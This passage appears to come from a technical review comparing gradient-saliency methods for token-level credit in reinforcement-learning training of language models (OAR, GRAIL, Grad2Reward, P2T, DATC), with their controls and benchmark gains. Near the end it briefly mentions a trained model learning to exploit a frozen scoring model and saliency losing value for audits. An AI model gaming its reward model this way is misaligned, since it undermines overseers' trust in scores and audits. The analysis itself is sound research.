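For the two larger models, the averages combine single-attempt accuracy on five benchmarks with the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts on three of them. OAR-G beat plain GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points, but it beat the entropy baseline by only 0.3 to 1.3. It kept roughly three-quarters or more of OAR-P's gain, and its weight updates took a third as long. Updates took 1.4 times as long as in plain GRPO with OAR-G and 4.2 times as long with OAR-P. OAR-P's would have taken 18.7 times as long as plain GRPO's if the tokens had been masked one at a time instead of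 in batches.

How the answer was measured made a small difference. With masking, averaging the logits over the answer's tokens gave the best recall and the best accuracy after training, at 92.0% on GSM8K and 78.4% on MATH-500. Using only the logits at the last position came second in both recall and accuracy, with accuracies of 91.5% and 78.0%, and using the answer's log-likelihood came last, with 91.0% and 77.3%. The matching order suggests that better saliency scores lead to better training, although three methods would rank in the same order by chance one time in six.

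The rule that converts scores into weights mattered far more. Plain GRPO reached 75.8% on MATH-500. OAR-G reached 78.1% with a threshold of 0.3 but 74.2% with 0.7. Suppressing low-scoring tokens without boosting any gave 70.1%, and boosting without suppressing gave 61.3% in an unstable run. Results with the same kind of score therefore ranged from 2.3 points above plain GRPO to 14.5 points below it, so a failed training run is also weak evidence against the scores.

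### Gradients from the policy, a judge or a reward model

Other methods take the gradient of a different quantity or from a different model. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) uses the trained model's loss on its own answer. *Grad2Reward* uses a judge's verdict, which suits tasks that have no single correct answer, such as medical advice. P2T, from *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), uses a reward model, a separate network trained to score reasoning steps. DATC, from *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), uses a reward model that scores whole responses.

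| Method | Whose gradient | Gradient of what | Most useful control | Gain over GRPO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAR-G | Model in training | Change in the answer distribution | Random weights | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| GRAIL | Model in training | Loss on the answer it gave | Scores from deeper layers | 2.6 to 4.3 |
| Grad2Reward | Frozen copy of the initial model | Log-probability of its verdict | Gradient norms | 2.0 to 3.5 |
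| P2T | Reward model | Score for a step | Equal reward within a step | 2.5 to 9.4 |
| DATC | Reward model | Score for a response | Shuffled weights | 0.9 to 12.2 |

The gains are not comparable across rows because the benchmarks differ. The DATC figures, for example, are win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following.

GRAIL multiplies the gradient and the embedding entry by entry and takes the length of the result:

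$$s_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}}{\partial e_t} \odot e_t \right\rVert_2$$

Positive and negative entries can't cancel in GRAIL's score, as they can in ordinary gradient times input. For the gradient $(3, -3)$ and the embedding $(1, 1)$, the inner product is 0 but GRAIL's score is 4.24. Pala and colleagues standardise the logarithms of the scores and limit the weights to between 0.5 and 5. They give the answer tokens the maximum weight.

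Accuracy rose by an average of 3.6 points across five models. For the two Qwen3 models, the reported gains come from weighting only the wrong responses. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 57.7% to 62.0%, while weighting all responses raised it only to 58.8%. On Qwen3-4B, weighting only the correct responses lowered accuracy from 55.2% to 53.3%. Pala and colleagues suggest that errors are easier to identify from gradients than decisive correct steps are. But the fixed weight of 5 also increases the penalty on tokens in wrong answers, and a run that increased this penalty without using saliency would show how much it contributes.

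GRAIL has no random-weight control, but another of its tests partly substitutes for one. On Qwen3-4B, with all responses weighted, scores computed at the embeddings gave 58.2%, while scores from the first, middle and second-to-last hidden layers gave 56.0%, 55.1% and 53.4%. All four runs standardised the scores to the same average and spread, so the decline seems to come from the scores themselves. GRAIL also reports training with OAR-G, which beat plain GRPO by 2.2 points on Qwen3-4B but did 2.0 points worse on Qwen3-8B.

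*Grad2Reward* splits the judge's reward among the tokens with a softmax over gradient times input. A token's credit is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end. If five tokens have shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, their credits are 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. The first token gets the full reward whatever its score, and late tokens get little. Comparing the method with plain GRPO therefore tests the effect of weighting tokens by position as well as the saliency scores.

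A better test is to keep this scheme and replace the scores. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, gradient times input averaged 44.6 over four benchmarks, while the L1 and L2 gradient norms averaged 41.3 and 41.9. The norms did about as well as GRPO, which averaged 41.7 in the main results. This makes it more likely that the signed score accounts for the gain from gradient times input. *Grad2Reward* describes the norms as clear improvements over GRPO, but the GRPO row in that comparison repeats the untrained model's scores.

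P2T estimates the effect $I_i$ of replacing a token with padding on the reward model's score for its step, $R_s$. The token's reward is

$$R_i = R_s \left(1 + \eta\, \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}\right)$$

with $\eta = 0.5$ and the sum running over the step. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain GRPO averaged 48.0%. Adding the step reward equally to all tokens gave 50.6%, and P2T gave 53.8%. The equal-reward control is valuable because it separates the benefit of a second model from the benefit of the token scores.

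The last 3.2 points are surprisingly large, though. In a step of 50 tokens with a reward of 1, the equal part adds up to 50 and the saliency part to 0.5, so the saliency scores affect only about 1% of the total. Yet replacing the padding vector in the estimate with an end-of-turn token lowered accuracy to 50.3%. Repeating the runs and testing randomly assigned shares would help show whether such differences exceed the variation between training runs.

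DATC measures how the reward model's score would change if the policy made the sampled token more probable. It then gives more weight to tokens where the planned update, whether it makes the token more or less probable, should raise the score. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AlpacaEval win rate was 37.4% with plain GRPO and 49.6% with DATC, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points over three seeds. Shuffling DATC's weights within each response lowered the win rate to 32.6%, so the gain depends on which tokens get the weights. P2T reached 36.4% in this setting, which used whole-response rewards instead of step rewards. On the instruction-tuned version of the model, DATC's lead was 0.9 points, less than its standard deviation of 1.6.

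### What a training gain proves

Uneven weights can change the size of an update even when their average stays at 1. Suppose the five tokens in the first example have gradients of equal length at right angles to one another. The length of the update is then proportional to $\sqrt{\sum_t w_t^2}$, which is 2.24 with equal weights and 30% larger, at 2.90, with the OAR weights. Common optimisers rescale their updates and may cancel part of this increase. If they don't, a higher learning rate might have given plain GRPO the same benefit.

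A control should therefore use weights that are as uneven as the real ones. Li and colleagues drew random weights uniformly between 0 and 1. Rescaled to an average of 1, these weights would lengthen the update by only about 15%. Shuffling the real weights, as Hu and colleagues did, is a stricter control because it keeps their exact distribution.

*TIDE* (Zhang, Min and colleagues, 2026) is a good template for such tests, although it doesn't use saliency. Its weights combine the model's uncertainty with how far the model's predictions have moved from those of a reference model. On AIME 2024, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 36.0% with either equal weights or random weights of matched variance. Weights based on position or length gave 37.0%, entropy gave 39.0%, and the full method gave 43.0%. GRAIL's weights are highest in the first and last tenth of a trace, so comparing them with position-based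 weights would be especially useful.

Even a gain that survives these controls doesn't prove that the scores describe influence correctly. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) measured how much each token's probability changed when the prompt praised or condemned the solution. The most sensitive tokens were mainly words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". Reducing their weights by up to 20% worked best, but increasing them by up to 20% also beat plain GRPO, so a gain from either change alone wouldn't show whether these tokens deserve more or less credit.

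A token's influence can also differ from the credit it deserves. If a trace contains "17 × 4 = 58" and later corrects it, the wrong number may strongly influence the rest of the calculation, and an unsigned score would then reinforce it because the final answer was correct. An early plan may deserve a lot of credit but get almost none from a gradient on a fixed trace. Because each token's weight depends on later text, the weighted update is also a biased estimate of the gradient of the expected reward. It may still train the model faster if it removes enough noise.

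*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, defines causal credit as the expected difference in reward between the choice made and a stated alternative from the same state. It treats the outputs of judges and reward models as proxies until someone calibrates them against continuations or interventions. Saliency scores are also proxies that need this calibration, so the replacement test in OAR is more direct evidence about the scores than the trained model's accuracy.

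### Training for long on a model's own saliency

OAR-G and GRAIL compute their scores from the model being trained, so each update changes the scores used in later updates. Both treat the token weights as constants when computing the update, so the model gets no direct reward for raising its saliency. An indirect feedback loop is still possible. A sentence such as "So the answer is 408" tends to have high saliency, so training on correct responses would reinforce it strongly. If the model then writes such sentences more often, they could take up more of the score and leave less credit for the calculations. GRAIL's runs lasted at most 200 steps, which may be too few for this to appear.

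In a related experiment, He and colleagues checked whether the model assigned each token a higher or lower probability after seeing the correct answer. For the tokens whose probability changed most, they used the direction of the change to decide whether to reinforce or suppress the token. This reversed the usual update for only about 1.5% to 5% of tokens, but training collapsed within about 30 updates and the model repeated words such as "the" and "but". Saliency weights don't reverse updates in this way, so they should be safer.

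Another concern is that the gradients shrink as the model becomes more confident in its answers, but OAR-G still rescales the scores in every response to run from 0 to 1. The weights could then come mostly from rounding errors and the method's random noise. Using a frozen model avoids the feedback loop, but its scores may become less relevant as the trained model's writing changes, and the trained model may learn to exploit it. *Grad2Reward* guards against this exploitation by evaluating the final responses with two larger models that were not used in training.

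Saliency would also be less useful for auditing such a model, because training may have changed how the scores relate to its behaviour. Repeating the replacement test during training, on both a saved set of early traces and new ones, could track this change. A parallel run with shuffled saliency weights would show whether any drop in recall comes from the saliency weighting or from reinforcement learning in general.
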